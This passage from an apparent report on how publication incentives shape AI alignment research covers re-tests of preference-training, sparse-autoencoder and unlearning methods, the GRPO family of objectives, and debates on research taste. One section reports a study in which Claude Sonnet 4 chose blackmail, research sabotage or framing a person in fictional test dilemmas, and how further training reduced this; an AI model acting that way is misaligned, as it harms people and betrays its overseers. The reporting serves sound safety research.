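The three families of methods went through similar stages, but different people ran the later tests.

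| Methods | Proxy | Later test | Time to test | Did the original inventors take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's successors | Win rate with a model judge | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 9 months after SimPO | No |
| SAE versions | Reconstruction error at a given L0 | Kantamneni and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues; Smith and colleagues | 7 to 11 months after Gated, TopK and JumpReLU | Yes |
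| Unlearning methods | Wrong or unlikely answers to set questions | Thaker and colleagues; Dorna and colleagues | 6 and 14 months after NPO | Not in the first; TOFU's lead author joined the second |

The people who developed SAEs also played a large part in re-testing them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped develop four of the five versions in the earlier table, and he co-authored SAEBench, the probing study and the DeepMind update. People seldom work hard to show that their own methods don't help, which makes the negative results more credible. But the same few people designed several of the tests, so the tests are not fully independent of one another.

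Conference incentives only partly explain why SAE researchers competed on reconstruction error. BatchTopK and Matryoshka first appeared as unreviewed posts on the Alignment Forum, and some other versions came from company researchers, who have less need to publish, yet these researchers competed on it too. Convenience is probably a better explanation. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single processor to train each SAE, and reconstruction error gives a clear result immediately. Kantamneni and colleagues had to collect 113 datasets before they could measure anything other than reconstruction error.

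The evidence on whether negative results can be published is also mixed. Smith and colleagues released theirs as informal notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". But ICML accepted SAEBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in 2025, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in 2026. Besides negative results, each paper contributed a new benchmark, a large collection of datasets or a reusable set of baselines.

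The difficulty of the problem explains more in the case of unlearning. Researchers now design methods to resist relearning and test for it, but these methods still fall short of retraining. If a weak benchmark had been the only obstacle, a better test should have led to a robust method fairly soon. The benchmark did affect which partial solutions looked good. An author could report success on TOFU with a method that only made certain answers unlikely, and had little reason to run a test that might undermine the result.

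Matryoshka SAEs are the best example of a small change that was worth making. Smith and colleagues call Matryoshka "a fairly incremental change to the SAE loss" but credit it with substantial progress on absorption. Its inventors set out to reduce this known flaw and accepted slightly worse reconstruction to do so, which would have looked like a step backwards if judged by the usual proxies alone.

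## Which published methods are used to train deployed models?

Doing well in a re-test doesn't mean a method is used, and companies may adopt methods that nobody has re-tested. The best public record of what developers use is the reports they publish with their models. DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO appear repeatedly by name in reports from 2024 to 2026. Their successors are seldom named, but developers have used parts of several of them to train released models.

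### What the training reports describe

The table below relies mainly on developers' own reports. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that also releases its data and code. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) comes from Moonshot and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek, two Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. The entries for Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K3 come second-hand from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and its online chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Lambert was also the first author of *Tulu 3*.

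Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks an answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and training moves the student's probability for each token closer to a teacher model's.

| Model | Objective | Where it first appeared | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO | *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) | Reviewed paper |
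| Tülu 3 (2024) | Length-normalised DPO | *SimPO* (2024) | Reviewed paper |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | PPO with verifiable rewards | OpenAI's PPO paper (2017) for the algorithm | Preprint |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | DeepSeekMath (2024) | Company report |
| Qwen 3, larger models (2025) | Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1's pattern | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Company report, later in *Nature* |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO | *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) | Reviewed paper |
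| Olmo 3 (2025) | GRPO with changes from DAPO, Dr. GRPO and others | DeepSeekMath (2024) and several papers from 2025 | Company report and preprints |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot's own objective | Kimi K1.5 (2025) | Company report |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | GRPO for specialist models | DeepSeekMath (2024) | Company report |
| DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 (2026) | On-policy distillation | Conference papers from 2024 | Reviewed papers |

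Developers use methods from both conference papers and company reports, but they don't seem to wait for review. The reviewed papers in the table all circulated first as preprints. Ai2 released Tülu 3 a few weeks before SimPO was presented at a conference, and Alibaba's Qwen team followed DeepSeek-R1's recipe months before *Nature* published the paper.

*DeepSeek-V4* credits on-policy distillation to a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues and a 2025 blog post. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites another paper on the method, by Agarwal and colleagues, from ICLR 2024. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then uses them as teachers for one final student model. Earlier versions of the method usually saved compute by comparing student and teacher only on the token the student had written. DeepSeek's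 engineers compare them on every possible next token, because the single-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. The report describes this small change to an existing method without giving it a new acronym.

DPO has become less central. The Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports describe supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out, although DPO is much simpler to run. Olmo 3 was still trained with both, and its developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. An improved version of DPO therefore still has users, but probably fewer among developers of the largest models than its inventors might have expected in 2024.

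Any such table leaves out most of the models people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish complete training recipes, and Lambert notes that the most complex recent models come without full details. Ai2 gives the most detail, but its models have far fewer users than ChatGPT. A company might use a published method without saying so, or might have found it useless and not reported that.

### How GRPO works

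DeepSeekMath, a 2024 report on a mathematics model, introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a simpler version of PPO. PPO trains a second large network to predict how much reward the model will get from each point in an answer, then reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. GRPO saves memory by replacing the second network with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt.

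Suppose the model writes a group of answers and answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces even the useless steps in a correct solution.

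Training then maximises this quantity, averaged over the answers:

average over the answer's tokens of min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It starts at 1 and changes because developers usually update the model several times on the same batch of answers. The clip function keeps its first argument between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, making a token in a good answer more likely adds nothing more to the objective once ρ passes 1.2, and making a token in a bad answer less likely adds nothing more once ρ falls below 0.8. The last term penalizes drifting from the reference model, as in RLHF.

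*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) is an example of a small academic experiment. It trains a model with 4 billion parameters on two processors, using groups of eight answers and an ε of 0.2.

### What DAPO and Dr. GRPO changed

As with DPO, researchers could change one part of GRPO's formula at a time. DAPO and Dr. GRPO appeared as preprints in March 2025, about a year after GRPO.

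| Part | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling of the advantage | Divides by the standard deviation | Same as GRPO | Does not divide |
| Adjustment for length | Divides by each answer's own length | Divides by the number of tokens in the batch | Divides by a fixed maximum length |
| Limits on ρ | Equally far above and below 1 | Higher upper limit | Same as GRPO |
| Prompts whose answers all earn the same reward | Keeps them | Replaces them | Keeps them |

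Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives hard prompts more influence on what the model learns. Suppose the model solves one prompt in one of eight attempts and another in four of eight. With the division, the sizes of the advantages add up to 5.3 for the harder prompt and 8 for the other, so the harder one has 66% as much influence. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, or 44%. The Dr. GRPO paper describes the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts as a bias, but Lambert points out that a rare correct answer to a hard question may be what the model most needs to learn from.

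The adjustment for length matters because a model can write much longer answers to some prompts than to others. Lambert compares two answers with the same advantage, one 4 tokens long and the other 7. GRPO gives each token a weight of 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short wrong one, which can encourage rambling. DAPO gives every token in both answers a weight of 0.18, and Dr. GRPO gives every token 0.14.

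DAPO's higher upper limit, called "clip-higher", lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer can go from a probability of 50% to 60% before GRPO stops reinforcing it, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 lets the second token reach 1.28% in the same batch. This change is still small, but it can add up over thousands of updates.

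DAPO's other change is to drop prompts whose eight answers are all correct or all wrong, and to try others until the batch is full. Every advantage is zero for the dropped prompts, so the model would learn nothing from comparing their answers.

Some of these refinements closely resemble older methods. The advantage in Dr. GRPO is a rescaled version of the one in RLOO, which predates GRPO, although Dr. GRPO's change to the length adjustment is separate. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward, while Dr. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 0.857, under RLOO and 0.75 under Dr. GRPO. Lambert shows that the two always differ by the same factor, here 8/7, which usually makes no practical difference.

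### Are the successors better?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares DAPO, GRPO, RLOO and several other algorithms. Its main measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

DAPO had slightly higher pass@1 scores than the others on all three datasets. But it needed about three to six times as many samples per batch to replace wasted prompts, and its performance dropped significantly at 256 attempts. RLOO did well at every number of attempts and took little compute to train. ReMax, which compares each answer with the model's single most likely one, did worse at 1 and 256 attempts.

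A developer who cares only about the first answer might still choose DAPO, but the compute used for the extra samples could have gone to more training with another algorithm. The comparison provides little evidence about DAPO's individual changes, because a developer could use the higher upper limit without replacing any prompts. RLOO's good results are only indirect evidence for Dr. GRPO, which shares its advantage estimate but differs in other ways.

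Re-tests on small models may also miss benefits that matter to companies training large ones. Two other successors, GSPO from the Qwen team and CISPO from the company MiniMax, address instability in very large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, where the ratio ρ can fluctuate sharply for individual tokens. GSPO replaces the per-token ratios with one average ratio for the whole answer. CISPO limits how much weight the ratio can give a token but still lets every token contribute to training. Lambert suggests that both may be particularly useful in large models and less so in small academic experiments.

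### Do the components outlive the methods?

Tülu 3 gives a clear example. Its developers tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the last improved on their starting checkpoint overall. *Tulu 3* credits that version to the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues. Its loss is:

−log σ(β × [*R*(A) / length of A − *R*(B) / length of B])

This is DPO's loss with SimPO's averaging over tokens, but without SimPO's margin. In the earlier DPO example, *R*(A) was 2 and *R*(B) was −3. If A has 20 tokens and B has 25, the averages are 0.10 and −0.12, so the difference falls from 5 to 0.22. Developers therefore need a much larger β than in ordinary DPO.

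After comparing methods, the Tülu 3 developers rejected SimPO as a whole but used one of its components in the method they chose. Counting only the methods named in training recipes would miss this contribution. Citation counts would not help much either, because the developers cite the same paper for the method they rejected and the component they kept.

Length normalisation may not have been essential. Ahrabian and colleagues also studied length-normalised DPO, and found that it, DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of one another on average when each used its best settings. However, length-normalised DPO and SimPO both did better than DPO across the whole range of settings. Length normalisation may therefore have made good results easier to find without making the best result much better.

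Olmo 3 offers stronger evidence because it combines parts from several papers. Its reinforcement learning method, OlmoRL, starts with GRPO and adds DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, removal of prompts that provide no training signal, and adjustment for length. It also uses Dr. GRPO's advantage calculation, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and a correction from other work for small differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model.

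Ai2's developers could not have adopted both DAPO and Dr. GRPO in full, because they handle length normalisation and the standard deviation differently. They could combine parts of each only because both papers described their changes individually. This is the best evidence for incremental method papers, since several small changes by different groups ended up in one released model. It also suggests that papers are most useful when they include ablations, which help developers decide which parts to take.

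Olmo 3's preference data also draws on published work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a preference pair can be useful even if both answers come from weak models, as long as one is clearly better. Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on answers from two smaller models raised its average score by 5.2 points with SimPO and about a point more with DPO. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. According to Lambert, the developers of SmolLM 3 came up with the same pairing independently, so developers may use a published idea without having taken it from the paper.

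Kimi K2.5's training objective subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and divides by the total number of tokens, as DAPO does. These similarities don't establish that Moonshot adopted either choice from those papers, because it describes the objective as a modification of the one for Kimi K1.5, which came out before both. The new part is a rule that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote the answer. *Kimi K2.5* describes this rule as essential for stable training on long tasks with software tools, and acknowledges that it resembles recent proposals by others.

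There is less evidence that deployed models use DPO's successors. Of the seven that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, only SimPO contributed to a recipe in the table, and it contributed only one component.

Adoption doesn't prove quality either. SLiC-HF was the first modern direct alignment algorithm, yet it did not catch on, and Lambert says it is hard to untangle why research methods spread. DPO was easy to implement and needed less computing power than reinforcement learning, so it could have become popular even if its results were no better. Familiarity probably matters too. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with GRPO and settings close to those in its earlier work. GRPO therefore worked well enough to keep, but the report does not compare it with every successor. Changing a reliable system for a small gain could easily cost a company more than the gain is worth.

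### Constitutional AI

Some influential methods owed little to conference review. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in a 2022 preprint as a way to train a harmless assistant with fewer human labels. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better follows the principles, and its choices replace human labels in otherwise ordinary RLHF.

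The second stage changes where the labels come from and leaves most of RLHF alone, so it could pass for an incremental change. But it let developers state what they wanted in words, without collecting thousands of new human judgements each time they changed their minds. Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, though its current methods differ from those of 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which may or may not have taken the idea from Anthropic, also use models to score open-ended answers against written criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this replaced conventional reward models and needed only a small set of human annotations.

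### Better data with the same loss function

Anthropic's later work shows how much a team can gain without a new loss function. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model chose the harmful action in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained it further with supervised fine-tuning and changed only the examples.

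| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test, but helped only a little. Adding an explanation of why the behaviour was right produced most of the improvement. The advice examples were the most efficient, even though a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it.

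Kutasov and colleagues also removed individual steps from their procedure for writing the advice examples. Without the step in which Claude improved the prompts, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate. The rate was 19% when they removed the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Method papers routinely include ablations like these, but here they test a way of writing data.

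Anthropic's researchers distrusted their own benchmark. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. An outside researcher who saw only the benchmark score would have had no reason to prefer the advice examples to the larger set of test-like dilemmas.

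A further experiment used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in tests on a smaller model the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic adopted these techniques quickly, without a conference paper, and has applied them to every production model since Opus 4.5.

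Anthropic also changed its reinforcement learning tasks and rewards, so the improvement in those production models does not measure the effect of the data alone. The controlled experiments are better evidence, but they mostly used smaller or older models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they did not document. Other laboratories would have to repeat the experiments on their own models to find out how well the approach transfers.

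## Do publication incentives draw alignment researchers away from more important problems?

The most serious complaint about publication incentives is that they lead alignment researchers to work on the wrong problems, even when the papers are sound. A method can pass every re-test, and even help train a deployed model, without solving an important problem. Critics who think the field has gone wrong disagree about the cause, and some don't blame conferences.

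### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to follow up.

Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher often finds out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing. At six months per project, a student chooses only about ten problems during a five-year doctorate. Nanda therefore advises newcomers to borrow other people's judgement. They can predict a mentor's advice before asking for it and, if they guess wrong, work out why. They can also predict a paper's results before reading them. Nanda also advises them to begin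 with projects that give clear feedback quickly, and to expect to rely on mentors or established research directions for the larger choices.

This advice is sensible, but it suggests that publication incentives can also influence research more slowly. Nanda warns that papers are a biased sample because of what gets published. If conferences favour new methods, a student who learns from accepted papers may come to find new methods promising, even without caring about publication. Similarly, a former academic physicist who now works on alignment argued in a forum essay that people with the wrong idea of what a successful project looks like will develop bad taste.

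### The case that researchers choose easy problems

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), another forum essay, argues that most people in the field work on problems because they are easy. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

The central argument is about who stays in the field. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't trust their own sensors. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces modest results and feels he is making progress. Funders keep paying him because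 they can see those results, though they can't easily tell whether he has made AI safer.

Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second make enough visible progress to continue. After two years, 2 researchers remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. The easy problems have 94% of the remaining researchers, although nobody switched topics to please a funder or a reviewer. Rewards can therefore change what a field studies by changing who stays in it.

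Wentworth also thinks that newcomers "flinch" when they glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to start, turning to an easier version and finding a justification afterwards. He admits that this is speculation about what other people are thinking. He also takes for granted that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers to other essays for the evidence.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs and proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. The essay does not blame peer review. If Wentworth is right, better reviewing would help little, because the selection happens when funders decide whom to pay, and researchers flinch from the hard problems before there is anything to review.

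The physicist's essay does blame academia. The physicist argues that, outside commercially useful work, academics succeed almost entirely by impressing their peers, so they learn to admire novelty, fashionable topics and visible effort. For example, a 2018 blog post took a couple of sentences to explain an idea about AI systems that interfere with their own rewards. A few months later, a DeepMind group published a 36-page paper with simulations and diagrams that, according to the physicist, made basically the same point. The physicist grants that the paper added something, but says the original sentences could never have counted as a publication. The essay originally claimed that another paper, 22 pages long, would have made a nice little blog post, but that example did not hold up after one of the paper's authors replied that a post for the same readers would have been about as long as the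 main text.

The founders of the new Alignment Journal have a narrower complaint, that machine learning conferences publish some strong alignment work but put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on conceptual understanding. They want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 would fail that test, but the theorem by Gorbatovski and colleagues about how DPO's variants converge might pass. The founders have an interest in finding fault with conferences, since they are launching an alternative. They have also acknowledged that even specialists don't yet fully understand the effects of chasing benchmark records.

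### Is it a mistake to work on easy problems?

In a later review of Wentworth's essay, one forum member argued that much so-called streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because researchers should consider how likely they are to succeed. Suppose solving an easy problem is worth 1 and solving a hard one is worth 10, but a researcher has a 20% chance of solving the easy problem and a 1% chance of solving the hard one. The expected value is 0.2 for the easy problem and 0.1 for the hard one. If the chance of solving the hard problem were 3%, its expected value would be 0.3, making it the better choice. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so researchers have to rely on taste.

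The same reviewer said that Wentworth had some facts wrong, including the technical background of fellows at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The reviewer thought most of the essay was a complaint that other people's taste differed from Wentworth's. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers have to confront the central problem directly, since people with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

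A commenter who largely agreed with Wentworth thought that if many people worked wherever they could make progress, they would eventually solve alignment, but not before someone built dangerously powerful AI. If so, taking small steps would be a bad strategy for alignment because it has a deadline, even though it works well for most young sciences. Two people could therefore agree about every paper in the field and still disagree about streetlighting because one expects powerful AI much sooner than the other.

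The evidence on how many people choose badly is impressionistic. One commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety said the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem.

Opinions about particular topics can also become outdated quickly. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and gave sparse autoencoders as an example of exciting work. Within months, three groups had found that simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That result supports Wentworth's view, but nobody seems to have tested the theoretical work Wentworth prefers in a comparable way.

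### The case for publishing in academic venues

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged alignment researchers to publish more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) recounts that researchers outside academia told Krueger they didn't submit to machine learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger replied that they were overlooking people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Krueger also suggested that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess.

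Other defenders think that writing for reviewers improves the research itself. One, who publishes both on forums and in reviewed venues, argued that researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress even when a reviewer would quickly find that the work repeats earlier results or has an obvious gap. Transformer reports a similar complaint from researchers in natural language processing, who say newcomers to interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods. Formal definitions and well-described experiments also give other people specific claims to dispute.

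One commenter had found that conferences rarely rule out safety topics, despite frequent claims that they do, but that unfamiliar ideas took more work to explain and justify. The commenter also thought that machine learning favours method papers by putting too much emphasis on an "algorithmic contribution", and that it undervalues careful evaluations and studies of how existing systems fail.

The main objection is that preparing work for a conference reduces the amount of useful research people do. The physicist guessed that for some people and projects it would cut useful research by half or more, and by much more if it influenced what they chose to study. The loss would vary a lot between projects, and an experiment that already has a benchmark and baselines should need much less rewriting than a new idea.

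The two sides are partly talking about different things. Competent reviewers can check whether a claim is clear, correct and new, whether it concerns abstract theory or a benchmark gain. The weak link between review scores and later citations at NeurIPS 2014 suggests that reviewers find it much harder to judge whether the problem was important. An alignment researcher could therefore welcome review as a check on finished work and still worry about choosing a topic to please reviewers.

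### Incentives on forums

Researchers who avoid conferences still need other people's approval. Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong, where readers' votes give each post a public score called karma. The physicist compared five recent posts by one author. Two took about a month of full-time work combined and earned 71 and 36 points, while three that took a few hours each earned 57, 60 and 121. Five posts are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because stories and wild speculation are more fun to read than technical details. The physicist's tips for earning karma included a catchy title, a subject people are already arguing about, and a conclusion most readers already believe. One reviewer suspected that Wentworth's essay got its 328 points because it was so provocative.

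Insiders also have a lot of influence. Authors can join the more selective Alignment Forum only after earning the trust of existing members, and Transformer notes that a job in alignment is not enough. Another commenter had heard that trends, personality and celebrity played an outsized role in which forum research people admired. The commenter who complained about new terminology on the forums said that the forums also reward approval from insiders. Neither commenter offered measurements.

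These pressures may be stronger in a small community. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, colleagues or partners who live in the same few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It cites a 2025 paper that compared research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with ape language studies from 50 years ago, and argued that in both, researchers with strong expectations could easily read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Reviewers from outside the community would be more likely to question such interpretations, though they might also dismiss a real danger because it was unfamiliar.

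Forums do treat some kinds of work better, including criticism and negative results. A commenter who had spent 23 years in academic psychology and neuroscience said that scientists who criticise a popular theory annoy its supporters and get little in return, whereas forum readers can reward the criticism directly. The DeepMind team shared a negative result on sparse autoencoders in informal notes on a forum. Forums are also much faster than conferences, but the Alignment Journal's founders point out that only the most popular posts tend to get a deep expert review.

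Researchers who write for conferences have good reason to choose problems with benchmarks, and those who write for forums have good reason to choose problems that people are already discussing. Neither group has much reason to choose unfashionable problems with no agreed measure of success, though these may be the problems where the field most needs people.

### What alignment researchers publish, and where

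*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) analysed 2,328 safety papers from machine learning conferences. Nine were about control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get round their safeguards. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them, and two were about AI welfare. Together, these topics made up 0.7% of the papers. But the number of papers on deception and monitoring had grown from almost none, so conferences do take up some new safety topics.

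Reviewers may have rejected papers on control and model organisms, or researchers in those areas may not have submitted any. Counts of accepted papers can't distinguish the two. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

Early-career researchers in the MATS programme publish both at conferences and in less formal venues. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of the fellows who stayed on after the main programme published results in some form, including forum posts and code. Of those who published, 57% had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of the whole group. In a separate alumni survey, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, 68% had published alignment research, and LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%.

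A reader of Transformer objected that most MATS fellows do publish at main conferences, and that the rest work on things academics don't find interesting. The 2024 figures don't support the first claim, although later groups may differ. If the second claim is true, some fellows choose a topic first and then publish wherever people care about it, so a difference in topics between conferences and forums would not prove that the venue influenced anyone's choice.

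Fellows have good reason to want a visible record. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. In a survey, MATS alumni credited the programme with professional connections and a stronger résumé more often than with new skills, though the most engaged alumni were probably the most likely to reply. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications* uses publications as the most distant outcome the programme can measure, and acknowledges that they miss other kinds of impact. Judged by publications, Wentworth's Bob would count as a success, but Alice might not.

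### Other explanations for the choice of topics

Some questions are easier to study because the materials are readily available. Anyone can download UltraFeedback's preference pairs and a small open model, but there is no such dataset of labelled examples of a superhuman system deceiving its overseers. In a comment on IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader noted that its count of about 90 company papers was small, and guessed that researchers outside the companies might have written more than 90 on unlearning alone in the same period. If so, many outsiders chose a topic that had free benchmarks, though reviewers' preference for benchmarks could also explain that choice.

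Students and fellows also need projects they can finish. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a main programme of 10 to 12 weeks, in which fellows develop their research directions with mentors. Starting with an easy project also follows Nanda's advice for learning research taste, and it does lasting harm only if people never move on to harder problems.

Lack of access may rule out other topics. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. An outsider without access can test a new loss function on a small model but can't study how a company's unreleased model behaves during training. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

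Funders and companies also set research agendas. The funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Companies can discourage topics too. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on".

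Preference training is a good example of a company's influence. *What just happened* (2026), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that early work applying RLHF to language models was almost indistinguishable from what someone interested only in capabilities would have done. Its author believes that people in AI companies found safety reasons for work that also brought money and prestige. Others dispute parts of this history, including how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. But if academics took up preference training because companies had made it important, then conference reviewers had more influence on which variants they proposed than on which problem they chose.

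Researchers sometimes choose measurable problems even when they don't need papers. For example, the DeepMind interpretability team turned towards testable tasks, as Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Its members already have jobs at a leading company, so they probably didn't make the change because they needed another conference paper. They wanted to know sooner whether their work was useful.

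Publication incentives probably add to these pressures, but it is hard to say how much, because a project that needs few resources and has a benchmark is also easy to finish and publish.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that researchers will choose different topics when one particular condition changes.

| Explanation | Change in conditions | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
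| Publication incentives | Researchers no longer need papers to keep their jobs or grants | They take on less publishable problems with the same budget |
| Cheap data and models | Someone releases a free dataset for a neglected problem | Work on that problem grows on forums as well as at conferences |
| Short projects | Fellows get a year instead of three months | They choose harder problems |
| Lack of access | A company lets some outsiders study its best model | Those outsiders change topics more than similar researchers without access |
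| Agendas of funders and companies | A major funder or company changes its priorities | Its grantees and job applicants follow, even if conferences don't change |

Real events rarely change only one of these conditions. A researcher who gets a permanent job usually also gains money and experience. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority alongside negative results, so academics who then left the topic may have been responding to those results rather than to the company's decision.

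A funder could run a cleaner test with its own fellows. At the start of a programme, it could tell a random half that extensions would depend on their publications, and the other half that extensions would depend on experts' assessment of a private report on their work. Both groups would have the same time, computers and mentors. If the first group chose more incremental method papers, publication incentives would be the likely cause. If both groups chose similar projects, another explanation would be more likely, although fellows in the second group might still want papers for later job applications.

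Existing records could help test Wentworth's account. MATS already links application data to a 584-entry tracker of later publications. If the applications show what people hoped to study, researchers could check whether those who wanted to work on hard problems left the field, as Alice might have, or stayed and switched to easier ones. The tracker would have to include people who published nothing, since they may be the ones who attempted the hardest problems. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 such programmes, notes that retrospective studies of this kind could be cheap and need not slow the programmes down, but found that nobody had run one.

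## Can venues change what gets published?

If reviewers' preferences steer researchers towards small improvements presented as named methods, changing the rules for accepting papers should eventually change what researchers write. Several conferences and journals are trying new rules, though most have few results so far.

### Accepting papers that aren't novel

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year. Its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested in them, but they don't require novelty. A researcher who tunes DPO and a variant equally well and finds no difference can therefore publish the result without showing that it is surprising.

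The rule also gives inventors of new methods less reason to exaggerate. If a gain is within the margin of error, the author can say so and still have a good chance of acceptance. At a conference where reviewers want novelty, the same admission could easily get the paper rejected.

However, TMLR's rule does nothing to discourage incremental method papers, since a small gain backed by honest evidence meets the standard. NeurIPS chose 64 TMLR papers for the journal track of its 2026 conference, and at least 16 of them have titles that begin with the name of a new method or system, such as FedIndex or AdaCubic. These papers may not be typical of the journal, but they show that researchers keep inventing and naming methods even when nobody requires it.

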